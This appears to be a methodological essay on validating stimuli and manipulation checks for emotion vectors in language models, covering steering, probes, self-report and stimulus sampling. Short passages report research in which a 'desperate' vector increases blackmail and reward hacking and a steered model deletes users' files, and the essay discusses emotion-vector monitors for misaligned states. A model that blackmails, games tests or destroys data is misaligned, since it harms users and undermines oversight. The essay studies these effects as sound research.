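Suppose a sad film makes people more generous, and they also report feeling sad. The film may have made them feel guilty too, and the guilt may have caused the generosity. Their sadness ratings would be high whether sadness or guilt was the cause. Sigall and Mills made this argument in 1998, and *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) restates it. A passed check adds nothing if there is no rival explanation, and it cannot rule one out if there is. A failed check is also ambiguous, because the questionnaire may be at fault.

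Sigall and Mills allowed one exception, for studies in which the outcome does not change. A passed check then suggests that the manipulation worked and the hypothesis was wrong. Ho and colleagues got this result when their models rated the emotional scenes as intended but gambled much as before. Fayant and colleagues doubt even this use of a check, because the ratings may reflect something that merely accompanies the intended state. In a model, they could reflect the ability to label a scene it has just written.

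Fayant and colleagues also asked 101 researchers at a conference to review an invented abstract about whether likeable speakers are more persuasive. Half read a version that reported a successful check of the speaker's likeability. Of those whose version had no check, 71% said that adding one would justify the causal conclusion, but only 40% of those whose version had one said that it did. Many researchers apparently expect a missing check to support a causal conclusion better than they think a reported one does. About 78% considered a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment.

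Published manipulation checks also rarely fail. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of experiments on moral dilemmas, the check succeeded for 56 of the 58 effects from studies that included one. Because almost every published manipulation passes, these checks do little to separate good manipulations from bad ones.

### Whether asking changes the state

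Hauser and colleagues argue that a manipulation check can itself be a manipulation. A questionnaire about compassion, for example, shifts participants' attention from the person they have just watched suffer to their own feelings. In one study the paper describes, sorrow made people less satisfied with their lives in general, but the effect disappeared when researchers first asked them how they felt. The question apparently led participants to connect the sorrow to its cause. In other studies, rating one's anger changed the cardiovascular response to a provocation, and naming the emotion in a photographed face weakened the response in the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion.

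Moving the check to the end of the experiment prevents it from affecting the outcome, but by then the state may have faded. People may also infer what they felt from what they did. For example, someone who has just punished another participant may conclude that they were angry. Hauser and colleagues prefer to test the manipulation in a separate pilot study, or to use measures that participants don't notice, such as the number of fearful words in an essay. Researchers can find out whether a check interferes by running the experiment with and without it.

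Fiedler and colleagues accept that obvious questions can do harm but reject the conclusion that researchers may be better off without checks. The prediction that a change in $x$ causes a change in $y$ presupposes that $x$ changed, so an experiment without evidence that $x$ changed has not tested the prediction. They recommend cleverer checks that do not depend on the outcome measure. Good mood, for instance, should speed up responses and increase creativity, so researchers can use a set of such effects to confirm the mood without asking about it. They do not demand a check in every experiment, since a pilot study or earlier work with the same procedure can be enough.

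Both sides favour pilot studies and unobtrusive measures, so they agree on more than their titles suggest. Their disagreement matters even less for models, because a question at the end of a conversation cannot alter the activations at earlier tokens, and researchers can question one copy of the model while another goes straight to the task. The problem returns if they ask the question and then continue the same conversation. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* cites Martorell and Bianchi's finding, from a study of numeric self-reports, that asking a model to rate its state displaces the state.

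### Confounding checks

A confounding check measures variables that the manipulation should *not* have changed. Perdue and Summers (1986) reviewed 34 marketing experiments from the preceding decade and found that most researchers knew about manipulation checks but few systematically looked for confounds. In *Guidelines for Conducting Research and Publishing in Marketing*, Summers (2001) advises young researchers to examine both the manipulation and possible confounds in a pretest. The statistical paper *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* also recommends measuring possible confounds alongside the manipulation check.

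The confound may be a broader version of the intended state. Fiedler and colleagues discuss experiments in which thinking about a funeral makes people more politically conservative. Researchers attribute this to thoughts of death, but the cause may be a general sense of incompleteness. Interrupting people during a task may have a similar effect, although it has nothing to do with death.

Claude's "desperate" vector could have a confound of this kind, since the published "desperate" story set in the pawn shop is also about money trouble. Fiedler and colleagues describe the value of a check in terms of odds, and their reasoning fits this case. Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the vector tracks desperation, $M$ the hypothesis that it tracks money trouble, and $R$ the result of a test. Then

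$$\frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(M \mid R)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(M)} \times \frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R \mid M)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much the result should change the odds. Suppose the test is a message from a man who faces eviction, and a high score has a probability of 0.9 under either hypothesis. The ratio is 1, so a high score doesn't change the odds. Now suppose the message comes from a wealthy mother whose child has disappeared. If a high score has a probability of 0.9 under $D$ and 0.1 under $M$, it multiplies the odds in favour of desperation by nine.

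Some of the controls in earlier experiments were confounding checks, though they were not called that. Keeman tested a probe on vivid but unemotional narratives, and Tagliabue and colleagues tested theirs on injuries without pain.

### Three checks for a model

Researchers can check an emotional text for a model at three points: the text, the activations and the later behaviour.

Researchers check the text by asking independent readers which emotion it conveys. Agreement among readers supports the text's label, and Keeman's vignettes still lack this evidence. Such agreement is not evidence about the model, which might process a text about grief much as it would a neutral one.

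Researchers who check a model's activations need a measure that does not come from the same stimuli, such as a probe built from another writer's texts in another genre. If the probe's score rises, the stimulus has changed something in the model that other texts about the emotion also change. That change may still have no consequences, or may reflect something else that both sets of texts have in common.

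Researchers check behaviour by giving the model a task after it reads the text and comparing its performance with that of a copy that read a neutral text. A difference shows that the text affected performance, but not that the intended emotion caused the effect. The text might instead have suggested a course of action or distracted the model.

Passing one check doesn't guarantee passing another. A researcher who wants to call a text "fear-inducing" needs evidence from readers that "fear" is the right label, and evidence from activations or behaviour that the text induces that state in the model.

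### Testing stimuli with the probe they produced

It is tempting to check the stories by running the finished probe on them. If the stories about fear score highest on the fear vector, they seem to have worked. But they would do so whatever they were about. In the notation used for Claude's vectors, the average fear story exceeds the average of all stories by

$$u_e \cdot v_e = |v_e|^2,$$

which is positive for any vector that is not zero. The researchers built the vector by pointing it at these stories.

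Meaningless labels would also pass such a test. Suppose someone shuffles 2,400 stories into two piles of $n = 1{,}200$ and subtracts one pile's average activation from the other's. Suppose too that each activation has $d = 4{,}000$ numbers, which vary independently and by the same amount. The piles are random, but the resulting direction separates them by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{8{,}000}{1{,}200}} \approx 2.6$$

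standard deviations. On new stories, the separation would be close to zero. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the spurious separation smaller but doesn't remove it.

Testing on new stories by the same writer removes this element of chance, but the new stories still share the writer's habits, which may be why the classifier for lasting emotional states passed its held-out test. Using the probe to select stimuli is circular too. If researchers discard the fear stories with low scores and rebuild the vector, the categories will separate more cleanly, but on whatever the first vector measured. For example, if it measured mentions of sweaty palms, a larger share of the remaining fear stories will mention them.

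### How Sofroniew and colleagues checked their vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues avoided this circularity by running the vectors over a large collection of documents and chat logs unrelated to the stories and looking at the highest-scoring passages. These passages illustrated the intended emotions. Many different people wrote the documents, so a vector that depended heavily on one of Claude's stock gestures should have done badly. The lasting-state classifier failed a similar search, which shows that a probe can fail this test and makes passing it more informative.

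The highest-scoring passages, however, show only what a vector responds to most strongly. Researchers can't tell from them how much fear the vector misses or how often a mid-range score is wrong. To estimate either, they would need to sample passages across the full range of scores and have readers label them without seeing the scores.

The researchers also examined which tokens each vector makes the model more likely to produce. The top five included "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for the "sad" vector, and "urgent" and "bankrupt" for the "desperate" vector.

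As a further check, the researchers wrote 12 user messages, each implying one emotion without naming it. For example, a message about a dog's death implied sadness, and one about a break-in with a dying phone implied fear. They measured the activations at the colon just before the assistant's reply, and these generally matched the vector for the intended emotion well. The messages differ from the stories in both authorship and genre, since the researchers wrote them as requests for help.

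But the messages cover only 12 of the 171 vectors, and with one message per emotion, each result could depend on an incidental detail. The message for "desperate" comes from someone who has been unemployed for 18 months, has no savings and has just received an eviction notice. A vector for money trouble would pass this test, and would probably also favour the token "bankrupt". The stories, the list of tokens and the message could all share this confound, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

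All 12 messages activated the "loving" vector, even those about a stolen promotion and a break-in. This result serves as an unplanned check for confounding. Sofroniew and colleagues attribute it to Claude's tendency to reply with empathy, which fits their evidence that scores at the colon track the coming reply more closely than the user's message.

### Steering as a behavioural check

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 64 activities for the steering test on Claude's preferences, ranging from formatting data to defrauding elderly people, and used all 4,032 ordered pairs. Before steering, the Elo ratings were 2465 for "be trusted with something important to someone", 1374 for formatting data and 583 for defrauding elderly people.

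Next, they asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and recorded the vectors' scores on the words describing that activity. The "blissful" score correlated with the ratings at 0.71, and the "hostile" score at −0.74.

These correlations don't show that the vectors influence the choices, so the researchers divided the activities into two groups of 32 and added an emotion vector at the words describing the activities in one group. They scaled the vector to half the typical length of an activation and repeated the test with 35 vectors. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' ratings by an average of 212 points on the usual chess scale, which means that Claude would choose an activity over a previously equal rival 77% of the time. Adding "hostile" lowered the ratings by an average of 303 points, which reduces that figure to 15%. Across the 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect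 had a correlation of 0.85 with the vector's earlier correlation with the ratings.

#### The case that steering validates the stimuli

Arbitrary directions produced by the stories would not explain this close match. General disruption is also unlikely to explain it, because it would not raise ratings for one vector and lower them for another in the predicted pattern.

The answer format is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that the vector only made words like "joy" more likely. Claude answered with the letter A or B, and such a vector would not directly favour either letter, so the effect presumably came from how the model evaluated the activity.

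#### The case that it does not

A vector can have all these effects and still be a mixture. Let $c$ be the part that represents the emotion and $m$ the part that represents tone, vocabulary or another habit of the writer. If $g$ describes how sensitive the rating is to small changes in the activations, adding a small amount $\alpha$ of the vector changes the rating by approximately

$$\alpha\, g\cdot(c+m) = \alpha\, g\cdot c + \alpha\, g\cdot m.$$

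The experiment measures only the combined effect. A cheerful tone could raise the rating just as adding the word "delightful" to the description of the activity would.

Pleasantness alone could also explain much of the correlation of 0.85. Suppose every emotion vector is $v_e = a_e p + q_e$, where $p$ is a direction for pleasantness, $a_e$ is how pleasant the emotion is, and $q_e$ is whatever distinguishes it from equally pleasant emotions. If Claude's preferences depend only on $p$, then $a_e$ determines the effect of steering and strongly influences the earlier correlation with the ratings. The steering effects and the earlier correlations will then match closely across the vectors even if $q_e$ has no effect. The result is therefore good evidence that the stories captured pleasantness, but weak evidence that those labelled "blissful" captured bliss rather than happiness or relief.

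Xing and colleagues found that the part of a vector common to all sources produced most of the steering effect, which supports the same conclusion. A vector may steer well even with a large contribution from its source, so a successful steering test is weak evidence that the stimuli were clean.

Steering tests also need their own controls. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Emilio Ferrara repeated part of the pain study, in which a steered model chooses between buttons. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B pressed the button that promised relief but deleted the user's files in 3.5% of trials. The rate rose to 48.0% with the pain direction, but also to 35.6% with a random direction of the same length. With the pain direction, the larger Qwen2.5-32B pressed that button in 67.3% of trials when its description came first and 9.4% when it came second. Testing only the pain direction, with the buttons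 in one order, could have given a badly mistaken picture of its effect.

### Injected pain and self-report

Asking a model to report its own state would be a much simpler check if the reports were reliable. Ferrara tested whether they are by adding the pain direction to models' activations and asking the models whether they noticed anything. This method sets the activations directly, so a failure to report the state cannot be due to an ineffective text.

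The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Ferrara also tested both Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of additional weights, which Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the models from denying that they have feelings. Each model worked on 120 neutral tasks while Ferrara added a direction for pain, sadness or fear, or a random one, at four strengths. The model then chose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. Ferrara used three versions of the question and several comparisons:

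| Comparison | Explanation of a positive report that it tests |
|---|---|
| Sham run with no added direction | The model tends to claim that something changed |
| Random direction that alters the output as much as the pain direction does | The model notices a disturbance, whatever its content |
| The model's altered answer, with the direction removed | The model infers the state from its own words |
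| Steered model judging a neutral passage by someone else | The steering affects every judgement about emotion |

In the main experiment, the three smaller configurations named the injected pain in only one of the 36 combinations of configuration, question and strength. In that combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but it also did so in 3 of the same 120 when given only its altered answer. Qwen2.5-32B named pain in none of 2,880 steered trials, and without the adapter it answered in every trial that nothing had changed.

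In these trials, Ferrara had stopped steering by the time the model gave its report. When he kept the direction active throughout, at about the strength used in the original pain study, models still named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages by someone else, so this was not a successful check.

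The information was nevertheless available inside the models. A probe at the last token before the report distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with only 58% to 77% from the altered answers alone. After training on 80 tasks, models also reported the injected state correctly on all 40 held-out tasks. But this training may have created a new ability, and the ability did not generalize far. A Qwen model trained to report pain but not sadness described every case of injected sadness as pain.

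#### Whether "pain" was the right answer

The lack of pain reports from the models counts against self-report only if there was pain to report, and the direction labelled "pain" may represent something else. As a manipulation check, Ferrara steered Llama along this direction while it completed ten neutral prompts ending in "I feel:". No completion contained a word for physical pain. At the steering strength used in the original study, nine of ten contained words of self-reproach, such as "guilty" or "stupid". If the direction represents something closer to worthlessness, a self-report that doesn't mention pain may be accurate.

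This objection doesn't explain why the models so often reported that nothing had changed. They could have chosen the push with no emotional character, or said that something had changed without identifying it. Ferrara also let the smaller models describe their state in their own words, but they named pain no more often than their altered answers alone could explain. Unsteered models that read the answers detected emotional states that the steered models did not report. They identified pain in 15% to 79% of the answers written at the highest strength, and Qwen readers often identified sadness instead.

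#### What this means for a self-report check

A model's self-report of no effect is therefore poor evidence that a manipulation has failed. A researcher who discarded every stimulus that produced such a report might lose some that had changed both the model's activations and its behaviour, as the pain direction did.

A positive answer is hard to interpret for other reasons. Without a comparison, Llama's reports at the higher strength would have looked like introspection. Emotional texts make the problem worse because the model can infer the expected answer from them, as in the experiments with anxiety questionnaires. Ferrara's tasks were neutral, so they offered no such cue.

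His results cover two model families with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models have sometimes detected and named concepts that researchers injected. Even in the smaller models he tested, reports were more informative for some emotions than for others. At the higher strength, with steering active throughout, Qwen2.5-7B named injected fear in 37.2% of reports about itself but in only 7.5% of judgements about someone else's passage. A self-report check may therefore be of some use for fear in this model, even though it fails for pain.

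## Standards for building and reporting stimuli

Manipulation checks happen after the stimuli are written, when many problems are hard to fix. Researchers can prevent these problems more easily when they choose who writes the texts, what the texts are about and what to compare them with. Psychologists have debated how to choose stimuli for about sixty years, largely because of a mistake that studies of emotion vectors can easily repeat.

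### Sampling stimuli as well as people

To find out whether jurors trust children less than adults, several research teams filmed a child and an adult giving the same scripted testimony. Wells and Windschitl report in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that some teams found the child less credible, some found the child more credible, and others found no difference. A later study used 14 witnesses from each of three age groups. Credibility varied far more among witnesses of the same age than between age groups, so a random eight-year-old had about an even chance of seeming more credible than a random adult. Because each earlier team had filmed only one child and one adult, it had compared those two individuals rather than children and adults in general.

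Wells and Windschitl argue that if an experiment tests whether age affects credibility by showing jurors one child witness and one adult witness, its sample size is effectively one, however many jurors take part. With two witnesses of each age, there is still a one in three chance that both children will seem more credible than both adults, or the reverse, even if age makes no difference.

Even experts often miss this problem. Wells and Windschitl emailed psychologists a description of an invented study in which a man and a woman asked 1,020 strangers for directions and the man got more help. Fewer than 15% of the faculty members who read it objected that the study had used only one man and one woman, but 63% objected when the description named them as Frank Miller and Judy Tendore. Naming the writer of the stories used to find emotion vectors could also help readers notice that there was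 only one. For example, a paper could refer to "the model's representation of fear in stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5" instead of "the model's representation of fear."

In 1973, the psycholinguist Herbert Clark (not the Clark who reviewed the Velten procedure) made an influential statistical version of this argument. An experimenter who compares people's memory for ten nouns and ten verbs usually wants to draw a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. But the standard tests only allow for differences between participants, so, as Wolsiefer explains, the results apply to new participants only if they see exactly the same stimuli. Forster and Dickinson simulated such tests for *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, they gave false positives at least ten times as often as they should. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012)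 addresses this problem with a statistical model that treats both participants and stimuli as samples from larger populations.

This correction can greatly change a result. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) reanalysed brain scans of 111 people who had looked at 20 angry or fearful faces and three simple shapes. In the usual analysis, the amygdala's stronger response to faces was 26 times as large as its uncertainty. Once the analysis allowed for differences between individual faces, the figure fell to 2.8, and the difference between angry and fearful faces was no longer distinguishable from chance. The same correction reduced the evidence by only 4% for a task that drew on more than 7,000 arithmetic problems.

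In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) argues that researchers should choose stimuli mainly to rule out other explanations of an effect, and that five to ten can then be more than enough in many situations. He also recommends plotting the result for each stimulus. In one study, people were more willing to reveal someone's secret if the person had acted intentionally, but the effect was individually significant in only 11 of the 20 scenarios. The largest effect came from a scenario in which a man had cut himself, either deliberately or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspects that participants wanted to help the man who cut himself deliberately, not to punish him. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025), which he wrote with Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, adds Mix-and-Match, a systematic procedure for choosing stimuli.

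Using more stimuli averages out the peculiarities of each one, and plotting can expose a confound in some of them. Neither helps when all the stimuli share a quirk, as can happen when one model writes every story.

### Why the number of writers matters

Suppose that $W$ writers each write $n$ stories on each of $T$ topics for every emotion, and a researcher measures how much higher the stories about desperation score than the others. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain how to combine the sources of error in designs of this kind. For these stories, their approach gives the average difference a variance of roughly

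$$\frac{\sigma_W^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{WTn}.$$

The first term depends on $\sigma_W^2$, which measures how much writers differ in their handling of desperation specifically, such as by adding money trouble. In the second term, $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much the difference varies between topics. In the third, $\sigma_S^2$ measures how much the difference varies between stories by the same writer on the same topic. A writer's general style cancels out because every writer covers every emotion. A complete model would also have a term for combinations of writer and topic.

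Sofroniew and colleagues used one writer, 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, which gives $\sigma_W^2 + \sigma_T^2/100 + \sigma_S^2/1{,}200$. If all 205,200 of their stories had been about desperation, with the same writer and topics, only the last term would have shrunk. The table shows the effect with invented variances of 1 for writers, 4 for topics and 24 for stories.

| Writers | Topics | Stories about desperation | Writer term | Topic term | Story term | Standard error |
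|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,200 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 100 | 205,200 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.38 |

With these variances, 120 stories by six writers give a more precise result than 205,200 stories by one. The real variances are unknown, and a study with one writer cannot estimate $\sigma_W^2$. The formula treats the writers as independent, but language models share habits that adding more models won't average out, so some of the writers should be people. A researcher who only wants to know how Claude responds to its own fiction can leave out the writer term.

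Psychologists made a similar mistake when they induced moods in groups. In *Toward a Multiple-Method View of Mood Induction*, Sinclair, Mark and colleagues (1994) warn that researchers often assigned whole groups to one mood but analysed the participants as individuals. People in the same session share an experimenter and any interruptions, so treating them as independent produces too many false positives. Sinclair and colleagues modified the Velten procedure so that they could randomly assign different moods to people in the same session.

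If $\rho$ is the share of the variance that members of a group have in common, $m$ members carry as much information as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With the variances for writers and stories from the table, and ignoring topics, $\rho$ is 1/25, or 0.04. Twenty people in a room would then count as about 11, and 1,200 stories by one writer as about 24. No number of stories would ever count as more than 25.

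### A procedure, worked through for "desperate"

Most of the nine steps in this procedure have precedents in psychology or in studies of language models. Specifying who has the emotion and crossing the content of the texts with an instruction are inferences from the experimental evidence. The numbers and cut-offs are judgements that nobody has calibrated, so researchers should choose their own before computing any vectors.

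#### 1. Define the state and who has it

Suppose desperation means badly wanting to avoid something, seeing almost no acceptable way to avoid it, and starting to consider ways one would normally reject. When a stimulus describes a desperate person, that person has this state, not the assistant reading the text. A study that ignores this distinction can claim that the assistant is desperate when it has only used texts about desperate characters.

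Two people who have not seen the stimuli test the definition by using it to classify 40 brief cases. The cases include near misses, such as a widower for whom the worst has already happened. The definition fails if the two people disagree about more than six cases.

#### 2. Vary the writers, topics and formats

This step keeps one writer's habits or one kind of situation from defining the emotion. Van der Ben and colleagues call for a stimulus set that does not depend on any model. A group of writers made up of four people and four models from different developers, including the model under study, partly meets this requirement.

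The writers all write about the same 20 situations, only four of which involve money. The others might include a missing child, a failing engine at sea and a forged passport at a border. Keeman used six kinds of situation for a similar reason. With three or fewer, a response to financial betrayal could be mistaken for a response to an emotion.

Each writer produces six versions of every situation, for a total of 960 texts of about 120 words each. Each text is a third-person story, a diary entry, a message to a friend or a dialogue. Each writer uses one format for all six versions of a situation, and the formats rotate across writers so that each situation appears in all four. Judd and colleagues recommend crossing writers with conditions in this way whenever possible.

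The researchers set aside the texts by one person and one model for later tests. The other six writers supply 120 desperate texts for the vector, as in the third row of the table of variances. To measure how much the vector depends on the writer, the researchers leave out each of the six in turn, rebuild the vector, and check how well it separates that writer's desperate texts from the uneventful ones. An AUROC below 0.80 for any writer counts as a failure. The researchers also plot the result for each situation, as Simonsohn recommends. If dropping the four situations about money reduces the average difference by more than a third, the vector depends too much on money.

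#### 3. Match the comparison texts

Fong and Grimmer show in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* that assigning texts to readers at random does not isolate the effect of one feature, because other features can confound it. Matching the texts on those other features reduces this problem. In a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, the writer praises a field experiment on race in which the researchers generated a photograph and then edited it to make a matching photograph of a person of another race.

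The first of the six versions conveys desperation. For example, a tenant must leave on Friday and has nobody to call. In the second, the tenant has the same trouble but also an easy way out, a sister with a spare room. In the third, nothing much happens, and the tenant is expecting a routine inspection on Friday. The last three convey fear, sadness or anger. The vector is the average for the desperate version minus the average for the other five.

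Matching the desperate version with one that offers a way out helps separate desperation from bad news, which Keeman's matched pair about the college fund did not do. To check the match, the researchers train a classifier only on length, punctuation, tense and the amount of dialogue. The match fails if the classifier distinguishes the two versions with an AUROC above 0.60.

#### 4. Ask independent readers

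Human ratings identify texts that do not convey the intended emotion, or that convey other emotions just as strongly. Psychologists have long collected such ratings for Velten statements.

Thirty readers rate each text from 1 to 7 for desperation, fear, sadness, anger and calm, without knowing which emotion the writer intended. No reader can carefully rate all 960 texts. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* warns that fatigue can make responses less valid, and proposes showing each participant only some of the stimuli. If each reader rates 40 randomly chosen texts, the study needs 720 readers.

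Thirty raters is only a starting point. In *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning*, Buchanan, Elsherif and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers run a pilot with 20 to 50 people and use it to choose an acceptable standard error for an item's average rating. The researchers then simulate larger samples to find how many raters would keep the standard error within that limit for 80% to 95% of the items.

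A desperate text passes if its average rating for desperation is at least 5 and at least one point higher than its average for every other emotion. The set fails if fewer than 80% of these texts pass. If fear is nearly always rated as high as desperation, people may regard fear as part of desperation, in which case the definition of desperation needs to change.

#### 5. Compare the probe with static word vectors

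Barenholtz's baseline shows how much of a probe's success could be due to vocabulary. The researchers build a second "desperate" direction from averaged static word embeddings of the same texts. They test both directions on 40 desperate texts by the two writers they set aside and on the 40 counterparts with a way out. If the AUROC is 0.90 for the activations and 0.60 for the word embeddings, the activations capture something that the averaged embeddings do not.

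The set fails if the 95% confidence interval for the gap includes zero. The vector might still be useful, but the researchers could not claim that it represents more than the vocabulary of desperation.

#### 6. Cross the content with an instruction

For the crossed design, the researchers run 20 desperate texts and 20 uneventful ones, each with and without an instruction to feel desperate. This tests whether the probe mainly detects the instruction. The probe fails if the instruction raises the scores of the uneventful texts by more than a quarter as much as desperate content does without the instruction.

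#### 7. Test on human-written text and an unseen source

Texts by the two writers set aside provide a first test, but those writers worked from the same brief as the others. A harder test uses human documents that the researchers did not commission, such as oral histories or letters to advice columns. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that psychologists should likewise use new stimuli when they repeat an experiment, to check whether the original result depended on peculiarities of the first set.

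The researchers divide the range of scores into five equal bands and take 100 passages from each. Readers who cannot see the scores decide which passages show desperation. The probe fails if readers find desperation in fewer than half of the passages in the top band, or if the proportion does not rise from each band to the next.

#### 8. Check non-target concepts

This step is the confounding check from marketing research. The most likely confounds for "desperate" are money trouble, urgency and fear. For each one, the researchers collect 40 texts that contain it without desperation, such as a man cheerfully closing a failed business, a busy restaurant kitchen or a ride on a roller coaster. If any group's average score is closer to the desperate texts' average than to the uneventful texts' average, the researchers need to give the probe a broader name or build a new stimulus set.

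#### 9. Release everything

Other researchers can find a confound only if they can see the stimuli. Simonsohn discusses an experiment in which people chose partners from photographs, and one Black man's share of choices fell from 47% to 13% when he adopted an expansive pose. Large effects in opposite directions cancelled out, so the published paper concluded that pose made no difference for Black partners. The photographs might have explained these effects, but Simonsohn and his colleagues did not receive them despite several requests.

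A full release includes the prompts, the rejected texts, every rating and the score of each text. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* proposes a standard form for disclosing how researchers chose their stimuli. Keeman and van der Ben and colleagues have released their sets openly. A release is adequate only if another team can use it to rebuild almost the same vector, for example one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to the original. Later models may be trained on published stimuli, so it makes sense to keep a small set unpublished for testing them.

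### What published studies have done

The table lists the steps that seven studies are known to have taken. A dash means that no such step is known.

| Study | Writers | Comparison texts | Static word vectors | Tests on other material | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | One, the model studied | Other emotions, neutral dialogues | – | Human documents, 12 messages | Vectors affect Claude's choices |
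| Hollowell | One, Claude | Other emotions, neutral texts | Yes | 47,274 documents | Valence replicates in a base model |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Two models | 40 neutral stories | – | – | Arousal depends on the writer |
| Xing and colleagues | Three models, plus images | Other emotions | – | Seven sources compared | Source matters more than the model reading it |
| *Reading Between The Lines* | One, Claude | Other emotions on the same 25 topics | – | – | Vectors built for analysing simulated testimony |
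| Keeman | One psychologist | Matched scenes | Dictionaries instead | Crowdsourced texts, vivid neutral texts | Models detect emotion without emotion words |
| Tagliabue and colleagues | Two sets of sentences | Five kinds of control | Added later by Barenholtz | Conversations, injuries without pain | Pain overlaps with fear more than it first seemed |

None of these studies is known to have had independent readers rate its texts or to have crossed content with an instruction, though Hollowell and Sofroniew's team read samples themselves. Ratings are probably more urgent, since every label depends on what the texts convey. Crossing content with an instruction matters most for methods like the one behind persona vectors.

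### Objections

#### The cost

The human authors would have to write 480 short texts, about 58,000 words. If each reader needs 20 minutes, the ratings would take 240 hours and cost $3,600 at $15 an hour, which is affordable for one emotion but not for 171.

Using more models to write stimuli, computing word embeddings and releasing files take little time or money, so researchers can do all three for every emotion. They can limit the more demanding steps to the few emotions that support a study's main claims. Wells and Windschitl also accept that stimulus sampling is sometimes impractical, and they don't want journals to reject every study that lacks it.

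#### Human ratings may be wrong for a model's concepts

Sofroniew and colleagues wanted to capture Claude's own concept of each emotion. If Claude's concept of desperation differs from the usual human one, keeping only texts that people call desperate could hide the difference.

This is a good reason to keep the texts that fail the human ratings. The researchers could compare a vector computed from the texts that pass with one computed from all of the model's own texts. A large difference would be an interesting finding about the model, and nobody could detect it without the ratings. Human judgement also matters because the label is an ordinary English word, and people who read that a "desperate" vector increases blackmail will assume the word has its usual meaning.

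#### Human emotion categories may not fit models at all

People become desperate because they have bodies, families and rent to pay. A model trained to complete tasks might have internal states with no human counterpart, such as one that arises when it is running out of permitted ways to continue. The "desperate" vector could overlap with such a state, which might explain why Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors affect reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test without doing what the test was meant to check. The label "desperate" would then lead researchers to focus on distressed conversations when impossible tasks are more relevant.

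Researchers could test this idea with texts that contain no people or feelings. For example, they could give a model a timetabling puzzle and rule out its permitted solutions one by one. If the "desperate" score rose about as much as it does for desperate stories, "few options left" would be a better name for the direction. If carefully built stimulus sets for an emotion repeatedly failed the nine steps, that would also be evidence that the category does not fit the model.

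But the procedure can only test categories that somebody has thought of. To find an unfamiliar state, researchers would need to look for recurring patterns in activations without starting from emotion labels, and then use stimuli to help interpret those patterns. The objection is therefore a good reason to reject the assumption that a list of human emotions covers all of a model's important states, but researchers can still test whether a particular emotion is among those states.

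#### Causal effects may be enough for monitoring

Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that monitoring emotion representations could give early warning of misaligned states. An engineer might reasonably say that if a vector predicts blackmail, it doesn't matter whether the vector represents desperation, money trouble or something with no name.

This is right if the engineer has tested the warning on realistic conversations and knows how often it is wrong. The vector could then be called "alarm 17". But a steering experiment does not provide this evidence, because it shows what happens when researchers add the vector, not how often the vector's score rises before the model misbehaves.

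A confound can also make an alarm much less useful. Suppose a model is about to misbehave in one conversation in 10,000. An alarm that detects 90% of these cases but also goes off in 1% of harmless conversations is right about once in every 112 alarms. If mentions of money trouble also set it off in another 2% of harmless conversations, it is right only about once in every 334. Checking for non-target concepts would reveal the problem before anyone had to investigate the extra alarms.
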